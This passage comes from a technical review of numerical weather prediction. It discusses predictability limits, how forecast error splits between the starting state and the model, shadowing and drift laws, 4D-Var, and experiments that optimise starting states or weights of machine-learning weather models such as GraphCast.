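$$\frac{d\ln R}{dt}=cR^{-\beta},\qquad R(t)=\left(R_0^\beta+c\beta t\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The time until the error reaches a tolerable size $R_{\text{tol}}$ is

$$t=\frac{R_{\text{tol}}^\beta-R_0^\beta}{c\beta},$$

which cannot exceed $R_{\text{tol}}^\beta/(c\beta)$ however small the starting error $R_0$ is. They built a system with this behaviour from five coupled copies of Lorenz's ring of weather variables, each ten times smaller in amplitude and twice as fast as the one above it. The growth rate halved whenever the error became ten times larger.

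Brisch and Kantz then fitted the formula to published growth rates for the US Global Forecast System. The fit was good with $\beta=0.63$ and $c=0.1$, with time in days and the error as a share of saturation, and it gives a predictability limit of about 16 days. Halving a starting error of 0.1 gains 1.3 days, but halving one of 0.01 gains only 0.3. The evidence is thin because they read the data points off a graph in an earlier paper, and a weather model with a finite grid cannot show what happens as the error approaches zero. The formula also ignores that growth slows near saturation.

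Granero Belinchon, Bourgoin and Dubrulle (2026) tested the idea on laboratory measurements, without a forecast model, in *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence*. They used 1,000 seconds of wind speed, sampled 25,000 times a second by a probe in a large wind tunnel. They searched the record for analogues, moments at which a few successive readings nearly matched, and measured how the readings that followed diverged. The difference grew exponentially at first, then as a power of time, and finally saturated at twice the variance. It was closely related to the initial difference at short delays, but this relation had disappeared by the longest delays.

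In turbulence theory, the error stops depending on its starting size during the power-law stage, even though it is still growing. The wind-tunnel data only partly agree with this. The fitted exponent fell from about 0.79 for the closest matches to 0.42 for the poorest, but the theory predicts one value for all of them. Granero Belinchon and colleagues think sampling bias explains the drop, because violent gusts are rare, so they seldom have a close match in the record and dominate the poor matches. A few readings at one point also leave most of the flow unknown, so two moments that match there may differ greatly elsewhere.

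### Estimates of the intrinsic limit

The practical limit is the lead time at which forecasts made with present models and observations lose their skill. The intrinsic limit is the one that would remain with a perfect model and an almost exact starting state. Researchers estimate it with perfect-model experiments, in which they run one model from nearly identical states.

*What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) used ten-member ensembles, run for 20 days with a 9 km version of the ECMWF model from three dates in December 2015 and three in June 2016. The spread of midlatitude winds saturated after 10 to 12 days with starting errors of realistic size, and after 14 to 15 days with errors one tenth as large. If errors kept doubling every 1.8 days, a tenfold reduction would gain 6 days, but the gain here was only 3 to 5. Zhang and colleagues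 estimated that the first halving of today's starting error would provide about two of those days. Features smaller than 200 km reached their limit in less than 3 days, and those smaller than 1,000 km in less than 10. A single pair of forecasts with a different model on a 3 km grid showed similar growth over 10 days.

Judt began with much smaller errors, random temperature changes of about 0.01 °C, in a global model with a 4 km grid. In the first two days the error grew mainly in showers and thunderstorms, and its energy increased by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The doubling time was under an hour at first, then lengthened steadily. From day 2 to day 13 the error grew almost exponentially in the large weather systems of the middle latitudes, with the Z500 error doubling in about 1.8 days. The error saturated on day 17. Only one pair of runs was long enough to reach saturation, so Judt gives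 the limit of predictability as two to three weeks. In the stratosphere, the error had not saturated by day 20.

Rapid error growth in clouds matters less for present forecasts than these experiments might suggest. *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather* (Selz, Riemer and Craig, 2022) found that this growth limits large-scale forecasts when the starting error is very small, but is unimportant on average at present error levels. Durran and Gingrich (2014) similarly concluded, from ensembles for two winter storms, that large-scale errors may often limit even forecasts of smaller features. The starting errors in those ensembles were largest at the longest wavelengths.

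Upscale growth also makes the source $s$ in the law of Dalcher and Kalnay hard to interpret. The law fitted the ensembles of Zhang and colleagues well with a non-zero source. Those ensembles contained no model error, so Zhang and colleagues interpreted the source as error spreading up from small scales. After two critics raised the question of model error, Sun, Zhang and colleagues defended this interpretation for single-model experiments in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"*, but accepted that model error contributes when the law is fitted to operational forecasts. In such a fit, $s$ may contain both kinds of error, and a single constant cannot show how much each contributes. It therefore does not measure how much error a better model or a learned correction could remove.

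Sun and colleagues also stressed that smaller starting errors alone would not provide the extra 5 days, because the estimate assumes a nearly perfect model. They said the estimate might change once global models have grids finer than about 1 km.

### From hours to seasons

In the first hours of a forecast, errors grow fastest in clouds and showers. Model error is still accumulating from zero in the larger weather systems, and damping may be shrinking part of the starting error. After a day or two, the growth of errors in these large systems dominates, whether the errors came from the analysis, the model or smaller scales. Judging how much each source contributed requires archives of real forecasts. By about two weeks, most of the error in a single forecast is the $2C$ that separates any two unrelated weather situations. Smoothing or averaging the forecast can reduce this error, but a better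 starting state or a better model can do little about it.

Over the same period, the forecast drifts from the real climate, where it started, towards the model's own. The drift begins early. In the ECMWF forecasts that Lorenz studied, the average forecast moved further from the average analysis as lead time increased from one to ten days. Once predictability is gone, Sun and colleagues write, forecasts are equivalent to random draws from the model's climate. Seasonal forecasts can still have some skill, mainly because the ocean changes slowly, but their error now permanently includes the difference between the two climates.

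Bias makes up a larger share of the error in a seasonal average than in a forecast for a single day. In the temperature example, a bias of 2 °C contributes 4 of the 54 units of mean squared error for a single day, or 7 per cent. If the forecast and the observations are averaged over a 90-day season with about 18 independent spells of weather, the random part falls from 50 to 2.8, but the squared bias is still 4, which is 59 per cent of the error. Subtracting the model's average error for that season and lead time would remove the bias.

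## How much of the error in real weather forecasts comes from the model?

There is no single figure for the model's share of forecast error. Even for large-scale weather in the middle latitudes, the starting state contributes more error than the model for a week or more in some experiments, while the model contributes more in others. Researchers have mostly used two methods. In the first, they compare archived forecasts with each other and with the analyses, and attribute to the model any error growth that the starting state cannot explain. In the second, they start different models from the same analysis, or the same model from different analyses. In a few experiments, researchers instead forecast a simulated atmosphere, so that they know its true state.

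### Estimates from forecast archives

Differences between forecasts that start a day apart but predict the same day show how fast starting errors grow in the model. Actual forecast errors grow both from these starting errors and because the model is wrong. If actual errors of 50 m grow by 12 m per day, but differences of 50 m between forecasts grow by 8 m per day, this comparison attributes the remaining 4 m per day to the model.

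This works only if states diverge as fast in the model as in the real atmosphere. The differences between forecasts must also have the same structure as real analysis errors, because errors of equal size can grow at different rates. And the analyses must be accurate enough to stand in for the truth.

Lorenz introduced the method in 1982, using 100 days of ECMWF forecasts that began in December 1980. Over the whole globe, actual Z500 errors grew roughly twice as fast as forecast differences of the same size, so about half of the error growth was excess. The excess shrank, especially between days 7 and 10, when he adjusted the forecasts to give each wave component of the height field the same mean and variance as in the analyses. For the northern hemisphere alone, where observations were denser, the excess was about a quarter of the growth. From these northern results he estimated that a better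 model could make ten-day forecasts as accurate as seven-day forecasts then were, even if one-day forecasts did not improve.

Lorenz's adjustment was an early correction of systematic error. He fitted and tested it on the same 100 days, so it looks better than it would on new forecasts. He used it to show that improvement was possible and did not recommend keeping it in the model. He advised developers who did build in such a correction to remove it before changing the model's physics.

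Lorenz also saw that a more realistic model might make forecasts diverge faster. Part of the excess would then be growth of the starting error that the old model had underestimated. Simmons and Hollingsworth found that error doubling times in ECMWF forecasts did shorten up to the early 1990s (*Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction*, memorandum 2001, journal article 2002).

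In their comparison of northern-hemisphere winters, the Z500 error fell by about 60 per cent at day 1 and 25 per cent at day 10 between 1981 and 2001. The gap between actual errors and forecast differences also narrowed. Actual errors reached 60 m about a day earlier than the differences did in the winters of 1997, 2000 and 2001, and only 12 hours earlier in 1999. By Lorenz's reasoning, with a perfect model, errors growing from the same one-day forecasts would have reached 60 m that much later. His own estimate of a three-day gain applied to larger errors, so it is not directly comparable with these figures.

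In 1987 Dalcher and Kalnay attributed the source term in their growth law to model error, because the law fitted the differences between successive forecasts without a source but fitted the actual errors only with one. By 2001 this argument no longer held, because Simmons and Hollingsworth needed a source to fit even the differences. In the winter of 2000–01, the differences doubled in 1.1 days at day 1 and in 1.8 days at day 4. Model error could not explain this fast early growth. Simmons and Hollingsworth thought it more likely that improvements to the system had reduced the large-scale part of the analysis error more than the small, fast-growing part. Over four years, one-day errors in the northern hemisphere had fallen by 32 per cent for height but by only 11 per cent for wind.

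The archive provides clearer evidence at long lead times. In 21-day forecasts from the same winter, the differences levelled off near 150 m and the actual errors about 10 m higher. The average error over the season was 55 m. Because errors add in squares, this bias accounts for the whole gap ($\sqrt{150^2+55^2}\approx160$ m). But the model did not cause all of the bias. The forecasts sampled many kinds of winter weather, whereas the analyses contained only the weather of that one winter. From eastern North America to Asia, the average forecast was in some places closer to the long-term climate than to that winter's average. Over the Pacific and western North America, the error looked more like model bias.

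Researchers have also used growth laws to study why forecasts improved. In *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, Källén and Magnusson (2013) combined these laws with forecasts from the ERA-Interim reanalysis, which used a fixed system and so could improve only through additional observations. They concluded that model improvements were the main contributor over 30 years, that better starting states contributed a lot around 2000, and that changes in the observations contributed less. But *Dependence on initial conditions versus model formulations for medium-range forecast error variations* (Magnusson, Chen and colleagues, 2019) says the full 2013 study found similar contributions from the model and the starting states. The two contributions are hard to separate because a better model also produces better starting states.

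### A 40 per cent fall in model error?

The most detailed estimate from archived forecasts is in Bednář and Kantz's *Analysis of model error in forecast errors of extended atmospheric Lorenz 05* (2024). They fitted Dalcher and Kalnay's law to yearly averages of ECMWF's Z500 errors in the northern hemisphere from 1987 to 2011, but applied it to the root-mean-square error $R$, so small errors grow at the rate $\lambda R+\beta$. The source term $\beta$ fell from 5.6 to 3.4 m per day, which they interpret as a 40 per cent reduction in model error.

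Since a source can also represent errors spreading up from small scales, they needed a way to distinguish these from model error. They fitted each error curve twice, once over its whole length and once over only the early part without the saturation factor, and compared the two values of $\lambda$. If the model is perfect but contains small, fast features, small errors grow fastest and the early fit gives the higher $\lambda$. If the model lacks those features, its errors at successive moments are nearly unrelated and partly cancel, so they accumulate more and more slowly and the early fit gives the lower $\lambda$.

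Bednář and Kantz studied this in versions of Lorenz's ring of weather variables with one, two or three scales of motion. When the three-scale system forecast itself, the early fit gave 0.35 per day and the full fit 0.14. When the one-scale system forecast the three-scale one, the early fit gave 0.25 and the full fit 0.38. The one-scale model was less sensitive to its starting state, but its forecasts were much worse because leaving out the small scales added more error than the lower sensitivity prevented.

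In the ECMWF data, the early fit to the actual errors gave a growth rate of about 0.25 per day. This is below the 0.35 used for the full fit, which indicates model error. The early fit to the differences between successive forecasts generally gave at least 0.35, and the rate rose over the years as the model represented smaller features. This rise is evidence that starting errors grew faster in the newer model versions even as $\beta$ fell.

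The test detects model error but does not show how much of $\beta$ that error accounts for. The differences between forecasts also had a source term, about 2.8 m per day throughout the period, even though they contain no new model error. The table lists it with the other figures.

| | 1987 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting error | 16 m | 6 m |
| Initial growth of the starting error, at 0.35 per day | 5.6 m per day | 2.1 m per day |
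| Source in the actual errors | 5.6 m per day | 3.4 m per day |
| Source in the differences between forecasts | 2.8 m per day | 2.8 m per day |

If the whole source in the actual errors is model error, the model's share of the initial error growth rose from 50 to 62 per cent, because the starting states improved faster than the model. If 2.8 m per day of the source is growth from small scales, model error fell by nearly 80 per cent, from 2.8 to 0.6 m per day, and its share fell from 25 to 11 per cent. For 2011, the crossover formula for a single variable has model error overtaking the starting error in just under three days in the first case and never in the second. Subtracting 2.8 m per day is a rough correction because the two curves start from different kinds of error, but Bednář and Kantz note that the curves had become similar by the later years.

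A higher fitted $\lambda$ can also be offset by a lower $\beta$. Ignoring saturation, an error of 40 m that grows by 17.4 m per day fits $\lambda=0.35$ and $\beta=3.4$, but it fits $\lambda=0.40$ and $\beta=1.4$ just as well. Only small errors at short lead times can distinguish the two pairs, and that is where uncertainty in the analysis matters most. Bednář and Kantz therefore fixed $\lambda$ at 0.35, its average over all the fits. This made $\beta$ more stable, but its size then depended on the chosen $\lambda$. The saturation level is uncertain too. For the southern winter of 2001, Simmons and Hollingsworth obtained 144 m from ten days of forecast differences and 170 m from 21 days.

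### Swapping starting states between models

An experiment can compare the effects of model and initial-condition differences directly, without relying on the growth law. Magnusson and colleagues ran a model from the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL) from ECMWF analyses and again from analyses by the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP). They compared these forecasts with those that ECMWF and NCEP had made from their own analyses. The comparison gave two pairs of forecasts with the same starting state but different models, and one pair with the same model but different starting states. The forecasts started every fifth day from August 2015 to August 2016.

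At days 5 to 7, the ECMWF and GFDL models had similar Z500 errors in both hemispheres when they started from the ECMWF analysis. Both were significantly more accurate than the two sets of forecasts that started from the NCEP analysis. Magnusson and colleagues concluded that starting states accounted for most of the difference in RMSE for at least 8 days. The model had more effect on the mean error. In the northern hemisphere, the GFDL model drifted towards heights that were too low whichever analysis it started from, while the ECMWF model drifted slightly the other way.

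These two results are compatible, because adding a 10 m bias raises an RMSE of 60 m only to 60.8 m. The model can therefore cause most of the systematic error while the starting state causes most of the total error.

Individual forecast failures can also depend on the starting state. ECMWF's six-day forecast from 7 March 2016 was very poor over Europe. The GFDL model made a similar error when it started from ECMWF's analysis, which is its estimate of the starting state, but did much better when it started from NCEP's. In 2012, Rodwell and colleagues found a similar dependence in a poor ECMWF forecast from April 2011, which the UK Met Office's model reproduced when it started from the ECMWF analysis.

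Swapping one forecast model for another compares the models with each other, so it cannot measure how much error they share or how much each adds. Suppose the starting error grows to 40 m and a model adds an independent 30 m, for a total of 50 m. Replacing it with another model that also adds 30 m leaves the total at 50 m, so the model would appear not to matter. Magnusson and colleagues make the same point about their result, which they attribute to using two very different models of similar quality.

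In an earlier swap, described in *Intercomparison of Global Research and Operational Forecasts*, Roman, Miguez-Macho and colleagues measured how much the forecasts changed instead of how accurate they were. They used a coarse research model from the University of Utah and NCEP's operational model. In 17 cases from early 1993, changing the model altered the Z500 forecast more than changing from the NCEP to the ECMWF analysis did. This was still true at day 8 when they doubled the analysis difference in either the larger or the smaller scales. But the difference between the analyses probably understates the starting error, because both centres used largely the same observations.

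Roman and colleagues also compared forecasts from 1993 with those from the winter of 2002–03. The Utah model had not changed, and newer analyses extended its useful forecasts by only about 6 hours. NCEP's model and analyses had both changed, and its useful forecasts extended about 36 hours further. Model development therefore seems to have helped more than better analyses, but a coarse model may be unable to benefit from a better starting state, and one winter may have been easier to forecast than the other.

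Despite their different designs, the two models made similar errors. The Utah forecasts resembled the NCEP forecasts more closely than either resembled the real weather. The shared analysis may explain much of this, but so may faults common to both models, which swapping one model for the other cannot reveal. The errors also correlate because both are measured against the same true weather, which alone gives a correlation of 0.5 once the two forecasts have lost all predictability. At day 14, the 30-day average errors in the north–south wind had a correlation of 0.74. Some of this probably came from persistent weather that neither model could predict so far ahead, such as a blocking pattern over Europe that both missed.

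Shared errors also affect estimates of analysis accuracy. In the northern winter of 2000–01, the Z500 analyses of ECMWF and the Met Office differed by 9.7 m. The errors of the two centres' one-day forecasts had a correlation of 0.40. Assuming the same correlation between the analysis errors, Simmons and Hollingsworth estimated those errors at about 7 m for ECMWF and 10 m for the Met Office. Treating them as uncorrelated would have given 5.6 and 7.9 m.

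Verifying forecasts against a third centre's analyses avoids favouring either system, but adds that centre's biases. Magnusson and colleagues verified all their forecasts against Met Office analyses. Until spring 2016, those analyses had a bias that made every forecast look too low from the start.

### Forecasting a simulated atmosphere

The true state of a simulated atmosphere is known exactly. In *The role of model and initial condition error in numerical weather forecasting* (2013), Privé and Errico treated a 13-month run of a 2005 ECMWF model as the real atmosphere. They generated artificial observations from it, fed them to NASA's data assimilation system, and used NASA's forecast model to make 29 five-day forecasts for July. To remove model error, they repeated the experiment with a run of NASA's model as the truth. The table gives the gains in lead time over the standard experiment,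 which had model error and realistic observations.

| Change to the standard experiment | Gain, middle and high latitudes | Gain, tropics |
|---|---|---|
| No added observation errors | Very little | Very little |
| Dense, error-free soundings over the whole globe | About 1 day | 2–3 days |
| No model error | About 2 days | More than 3 days |

The dense network reduced the analysis error outside the tropics by 50 to 60 per cent, but the forecasts lost accuracy rapidly during the first one or two days. The rapid loss did not occur with the same network and a perfect model, so model error must have caused it. The dense observations had held the analysis close to the simulated truth, and once the forecast began, the model drifted towards its own climate. In the standard experiment, the analysis already contained much of the model's bias, so the forecast drifted less. Privé and Errico concluded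 that better starting states could extend medium-range forecasts by at most 24 to 36 hours in this system.

They measured "model error" as the difference between a NASA model and an older ECMWF model. This may be larger or smaller than the difference between either model and the atmosphere. They also could not calculate a rate of model error from this result, because Leith's law fitted the errors poorly.

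### Why the estimates disagree

Privé and Errico found that model error mattered more than initial-condition error, while Magnusson and colleagues found the opposite. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two studies treat the error that an analysis inherits from the model used to make it. Swapping the forecast model but keeping the analysis counts all of this inherited error as initial-condition error, so the swap measures only what another model would achieve from today's analyses. Removing model error from a simulated system also improves the analyses, so the two-day gain reflects both a perfect forecast model and the better analyses it helps to make.

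The model's share of the error also depends on the variable. For precipitation, Magnusson and colleagues found that the starting state dominated for 5 days instead of 8. They expected the model to matter much more for temperature near the ground, cloud and surface wind. Orrell (2002), in *Role of the metric in forecast error growth*, reported that Z500 errors can double in 1.5 days or less, but that model error contributes most to error measured in total energy, which combines several variables.

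The relative importance of the model and the starting state also differs between regions. Over Europe, the accuracy of forecasts in the swap experiment was most closely correlated when they shared a starting state. Europe lies downwind of the Atlantic, where the two analyses differed considerably and storms amplify errors quickly. Over the United States, sharing a model mattered more during the first three days. The ECMWF and GFDL forecasts separated fastest when low-pressure troughs crossed the Rocky Mountains, even when they started from the same analysis. The two models calculate the drag of mountains on the wind very differently, which Magnusson and colleagues consider a plausible cause. The model error in such places depends on the weather, so a correction would have to depend on it too. A global average hides this.

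Most of these figures describe systems that forecasters no longer use. The ECMWF series of Bednář and Kantz ends in 2011, and the swap experiment ends in 2016. Magnusson (2026), in *Perspective Paper on Lorenz (1982)*, applied Lorenz's method to recent ECMWF forecasts and used the growth law to discuss machine-learning forecasts. Forecasts have improved substantially since 1982, but Magnusson reports that considerable errors remain in near-surface variables.

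## Can a changed starting state hide an error in the model?

A forecast can match later observations even though its starting state and its model are both wrong, because the two errors can cancel. In the earlier one-variable case, errors grow at 0.35 per day and the model adds error at 0.7 per day. A forecast from the true state is off by 2.0 after two days. A forecast that starts 1.0 too low is almost exactly right by then, because its starting error has grown to −2.0 and offsets the error from the model. After four days, the forecast that started too low is off by about 2, compared with about 6 for the forecast from the true state. The forecast from the true state is more accurate only for about the first 20 hours, so comparing the two forecasts after that would favor the wrong starting state.

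A model trajectory shadows the true one for as long as it stays within a chosen distance of it, called the shadowing radius. With a radius of 1, the forecast from the true state shadows the true trajectory for 1.2 days, and a forecast that starts 1.0 too low shadows it for 3.1 days. No other starting state within the radius gives a longer time. The longest shadowing time therefore tests the model, because it already uses the best starting state.

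### Drift and the shadowing radius

Orrell and colleagues used shadowing to measure model error separately from initial-condition error. They simplified the solution of the linear error equation to

$$\mathbf e(t)\approx M(t,0)\,\mathbf e(0)+\mathbf d(t),\qquad \mathbf d(t)=\int_0^t\mathbf g(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

Here $\mathbf d$ is the drift, which omits the propagator from the integral, so each contribution to the model error is added unchanged. This makes the drift easy to compute by starting short forecasts from the true trajectory at regular intervals, for example every six hours, and adding their final errors as vectors.

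Orrell (2001), in *Modelling Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, estimated the omitted part at about 5 per cent of the drift after 12 hours and 10 per cent after 24, assuming that errors double every 2.5 days. The omitted part matters more at longer lead times. In the one-variable example, the drift after two days is 1.4, but the model contributes 2.0 to the error.

The drift limits how closely a model can shadow. Suppose errors neither grow nor shrink. The best forecast then starts half the drift away from the truth, on the side opposite to the drift, and ends half the drift away on the other side. It cannot stay any closer than that. Orrell and colleagues extended this to models in which errors do grow and shrink, and called the result the shadow-drift law:

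$$r\gtrsim\tfrac12\,|\mathbf d(t)|,$$

where $r$ is the smallest radius within which the model can shadow for a time $t$.

To derive it, they took a ball of starting states with radius $r$ around the true state. The propagator stretches or squeezes the ball by a factor $\sigma_i$ in each of several perpendicular directions, and the drift moves the resulting ellipsoid to one side. The model stops shadowing when no part of the ellipsoid is within $r$ of the truth. This happens roughly when

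$$\sum_i\frac{d_i^2}{(1+\sigma_i)^2}=r^2,$$

where $d_i$ is the drift in direction $i$. If every $\sigma_i$ is 1, the radius is exactly half the drift.

The law applies only if the trajectory stays close enough to the truth for the linear equation to hold, the drift is unrelated to the directions of stretching, the measure of distance includes all the model's variables, and the ball's volume does not increase. Even then, the law describes an average, and individual trajectories can do better.

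The volume condition does not quite guarantee the limit of one half. If errors grow by a factor of 2.7 in nine directions and shrink by a factor of 8,100 in a tenth direction, the volume stays the same, but the limit falls from 0.5 to 0.41 times the drift. The limit of one half holds if each direction in which errors grow is paired with one in which they shrink at least as strongly. In Orrell's tests with small models, errors shrank in more directions than they grew. The ten-direction example also shows that sensitivity to the starting state can help a model to shadow, because a small displacement can then offset more drift.

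Orrell and colleagues tested the law on a ring of eight slow weather variables coupled to 32 faster ones. Their simplest model replaced the fast variables with a constant. For a radius of 0.3, its drift at the end of shadowing averaged 1.74 times the radius, below the limit of 2. A second model replaced the constant with a term that depended on the local slow variable. At a radius of 0.4, this change lengthened the average shadowing time from about 0.5 to 1.9 time units, though it reduced total model error only modestly. Orrell explained that the new term had mainly removed the slowly varying part of the error, which accumulates instead of cancelling.

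### An estimate of four hours for a weather model

Orrell and colleagues then measured error in ECMWF's models using total energy, which combines wind and temperature at all levels. The starting perturbations in ECMWF's ensemble were about 45 units on this scale.

In the first test, a run of a fine-grid model served as the truth, and two coarser versions forecast it. The law gave a minimum shadowing radius over two days of about 80 units for the coarsest version and 50 to 57 for the other. A direct search for better starting states still left two-day errors of 114 and 82 units after 50 rounds of adjustment. Both errors are above the minimums, so the search did not contradict the law. The drift was uncertain because it had to be corrected for an extra error at the start of each short forecast, which arose as the coarse model adjusted to its starting fields.

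For the operational model, they used the analyses as the truth. Over a hundred days from October 1999, the one-day drift averaged $d_1=315$ units, and the drifts of consecutive days were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of $c=0.081$. If days further apart are unrelated, the total drift after $t$ days is

$$|\mathbf d(t)|=d_1\sqrt{t(1+2c)-2c},$$

which is close to a square-root law. It gives 574 units after three days, whereas errors that always pointed the same way would give 945. The curve matched the average forecast error for five starting dates out to about three days. Orrell and colleagues concluded that state-dependent model error was the main source of forecast error over that period. From a six-hour drift of 138 units, they estimated that the model could stay within 45 units of the analyses for only about four hours.

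A model error this large can still be hard to correct. The cosine between one day's error and the next was 0.081, so the best simple correction was to subtract 8 per cent of the previous day's error. This reduced the one-day forecast error by 0.33 per cent.

The main objection is that the analyses themselves contain errors. Each short forecast starts from one analysis and is compared with a later one. If the interval matches the assimilation cycle, the forecast's measured error is the analysis increment with its sign reversed. Even a perfect model has increments, because new observations correct errors in the previous analysis. Adding up these increments can therefore produce drift without any model error. Where observations are sparse, the drift can also miss model error that has carried over into the analysis.

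Orrell and colleagues replied that they asked only whether the model could shadow the analyses. A perfect model could shadow them within a radius slightly larger than the analysis error, because the true trajectory is that close to every analysis. But they did not search for shadowing trajectories in the operational model, and instead inferred the four hours from the drift, which analysis errors can inflate.

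Orrell later argued that analysis error would not explain why steps of 6 and 24 hours gave similar drifts, or why the summed errors from short steps matched the full forecast error for two days. In a small test system, tripling the observation noise also barely changed the drift. These are reasonable answers to the objection about random errors, but they do not address biased observations, which can make even a perfect model appear to drift.

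Errors in small features grow fast and saturate early even with a perfect model, and this could also produce the square-root shape. Orrell thought that would be a fluke and knew of no evidence that growth rates changed so drastically, but Judt's simulations have since provided some.

The result also depends on the measure of error. For Z500, the square-root curve dominated for only about a day. Orrell argued that model error is hard to see in Z500 because errors in wind and temperature reach it later and then look like rapid growth of the starting error. He illustrated this with another eight-variable model, where the forcing was correct for one variable and wrong by 20 per cent for the other seven. Fitting Leith's growth law to the correct variable gave a doubling time of 0.082 time units and almost no model error, but the true doubling time was 0.27 and all the error came from the model.

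### Fitting the starting state to later weather

In 1996 Florence Rabier and colleagues asked which small change to a forecast's starting state, called the analysis, would most reduce the forecast error two days later. They found it with an adjoint model, which traces the sensitivity of the later error back to the starting state. *Estimation of Key Analysis Errors Using the Adjoint Technique* (Klinker, 1998) repeated the adjustment several times and called the resulting changes "key analysis errors", the part of the analysis error that causes most of the short-range forecast error. The name is accurate only if the model is perfect for two days and errors grow linearly. The result also depends on the norm used to measure the size of a change, because the method looks for changes that are small by that measure.

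*The structure and realism of sensitivity perturbations* (Isaksen, Fisher and Andersson, 2004) tested the idea on ECMWF analyses from December 2001 and January 2002. In one case, changing the temperature over Japan by up to 1.2 °C corrected errors of up to 12 °C east of Japan two days later. The calculations were repeated with three norms. The resulting changes to the analysis improved the forecasts for days 2 to 7 by similar amounts, but they differed greatly from one another and in some places had opposite signs.

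Isaksen and colleagues also checked the first 24 hours against independent observations from aircraft, wind profilers, satellites and ground stations, often around 100,000 in each hourly slot. Forecasts from the changed analyses were further from the observations than the original forecasts for about the first 12 hours, and closer after that. The one-variable example has the same pattern. They concluded that the detailed structure of the changes did not represent real analysis errors. The test shows that a changed starting state can improve forecasts for a week without being closer to the truth. It does not show that model error was the cause, because unsuitable norms or nonlinear growth could have had the same effect.

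Many analyses rely on a similar calculation. In four-dimensional variational data assimilation (4D-Var), a weather service looks for the starting state $\mathbf x_0$ whose model trajectory $\mathbf x_k$ best fits the observations $\mathbf y_k$ over a window of typically 6 or 12 hours. It minimises

$$(\mathbf x_0-\mathbf x_b)^{\mathsf T}B^{-1}(\mathbf x_0-\mathbf x_b)+\sum_k(\mathbf y_k-H\mathbf x_k)^{\mathsf T}R^{-1}(\mathbf y_k-H\mathbf x_k).$$

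The first term penalises departures from the previous short forecast $\mathbf x_b$, and the second penalises misfits to the observations. $H$ converts model variables into observed quantities, while $B$ and $R$ describe the typical size of the errors in the short forecast and the observations, respectively. This version of 4D-Var is called strong-constraint because the trajectory must obey the model exactly. Any model error that affects the fit to the observations therefore distorts the estimate of the starting state.

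Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, trace how researchers have tried to keep changes to the starting state from hiding model error. In 2004 Kevin Judd and Leonard Smith showed that assuming a slightly wrong model is perfect can substantially bias the estimated state. They proposed using pseudo-orbits, sequences of states that need not follow the model exactly. A jump between the state the model predicts and the next state in the sequence can then represent model error, if it can be distinguished from observation error.

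Weak-constraint 4D-Var allows similar departures. It adds an unknown model error $\boldsymbol\eta_k$ to each step and a penalty $\boldsymbol\eta_k^{\mathsf T}Q^{-1}\boldsymbol\eta_k$ to the sum, where $Q$ describes the expected size and pattern of model error. The estimated split between starting error and model error depends heavily on $Q$. Suppose a 12-hour forecast is 1.2 °C warmer than a single accurate reading. If researchers assume a typical starting error of 1 °C and a typical model error of 0.5 °C over 12 hours, the method attributes 0.96 °C to the starting state and 0.24 °C to the model. Swapping the two assumptions reverses these amounts, and both results fit the reading equally well. Laloyaux and colleagues found in 2020 that the method can partly separate the two errors if they differ in spatial scale, but researchers must specify those scales beforehand.

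### Starting states chosen with hindsight

Machine-learning models have made it possible to search for starting states that improve forecasts over weeks instead of days. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind neural network trained on ERA5. They ran a forecast from ERA5, calculated how its error depended on every number in the starting state, changed those numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. They began with the first two days of the forecast and extended the period in three-day steps to 14 days. Calculating the error requires knowing the weather being predicted, so the method cannot produce real forecasts.

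They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. The mean squared error at ten days fell by an average of 86 per cent, equivalent to about 63 per cent in RMSE. The reductions in mean squared error ranged from 77 to 91 per cent. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and extended the period to 32 days. The Z500 pattern then stayed recognisably closer to the real one than in the ordinary forecasts until day 33. The optimised forecasts of most variables varied about as much as ERA5 did, so the improvement did not come from smoothing.

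On average, the changes strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Other studies suggest that this circulation is too weak in ERA5, so part of the average change may correct a real error in ERA5. But adding the average change to every starting state reduced the error by only 1 to 2 per cent over 30 days. Nearly all the benefit came from changes specific to each date, which a correction based on past averages could not supply.

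Vonich and Hakim then started a different neural network, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, from the states they had optimised for GraphCast. The improvement peaked at 21 per cent on day 4, when GraphCast's was 62 per cent, and some forecasts became worse. In an earlier study of a single heatwave, the two models' forecasts had improved by similar amounts, which suggested that model error mattered little. The larger sample suggests that it does matter, but the difference between the two models' improvements is not an exact measure of model error, because Pangu-Weather could use only part of each optimised state. GraphCast starts from two states six hours apart, while Pangu-Weather takes only one and has no input for vertical wind.

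The changes might also exploit quirks of the network, as tiny alterations to a picture can make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Vonich and Hakim considered this unlikely, because the average changes made physical sense and the error stopped falling at a clear lower limit, even with ten times as many adjustments. They also repeated 12 cases with a different reanalysis, MERRA-2, and obtained equal or slightly larger improvements. This shows that the result does not depend on using ERA5 as the truth, but not that the optimised states are closer to the real atmosphere.

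### Changing the model instead

In the November 2026 study, Vonich and Hakim compared changing the starting state with changing GraphCast itself. To change GraphCast, they used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the network's original weights fixed and adds a correction to each chosen weight matrix. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so it has few adjustable numbers. They fitted a separate set of corrections for each of 36 dates in 2017, again with knowledge of the following ten days.

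Changing only the starting state reduced the forecast loss, a weighted mean squared error, by 79 per cent over the ten days. Changing only the model's weights reduced it by 76 per cent, and changing both reduced it by 80 per cent. Penalties that favoured one kind of change over the other made little difference to the combined result. Because correcting the model reduced the loss almost as much as correcting the starting state, a good fit in this experiment could not show where the error had come from.

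To separate errors in the starting state from errors in the model, they used Pangu-Weather to check each proposed change to the state, and called this check a gate. At every step, they calculated one small change to the state and one to GraphCast's weights, then tested the state change in ten-day forecasts with both models. If both forecasts improved, they kept the state change. If only GraphCast's improved, they rejected it and changed the weights. If GraphCast's did not improve, they changed nothing. In the first round of 200 steps, which fitted five days of weather, 17 per cent of the steps changed the state, 45 per cent changed the weights and 38 per cent changed nothing. In the second round, which fitted ten days, the shares were 10, 22 and 68 per cent.

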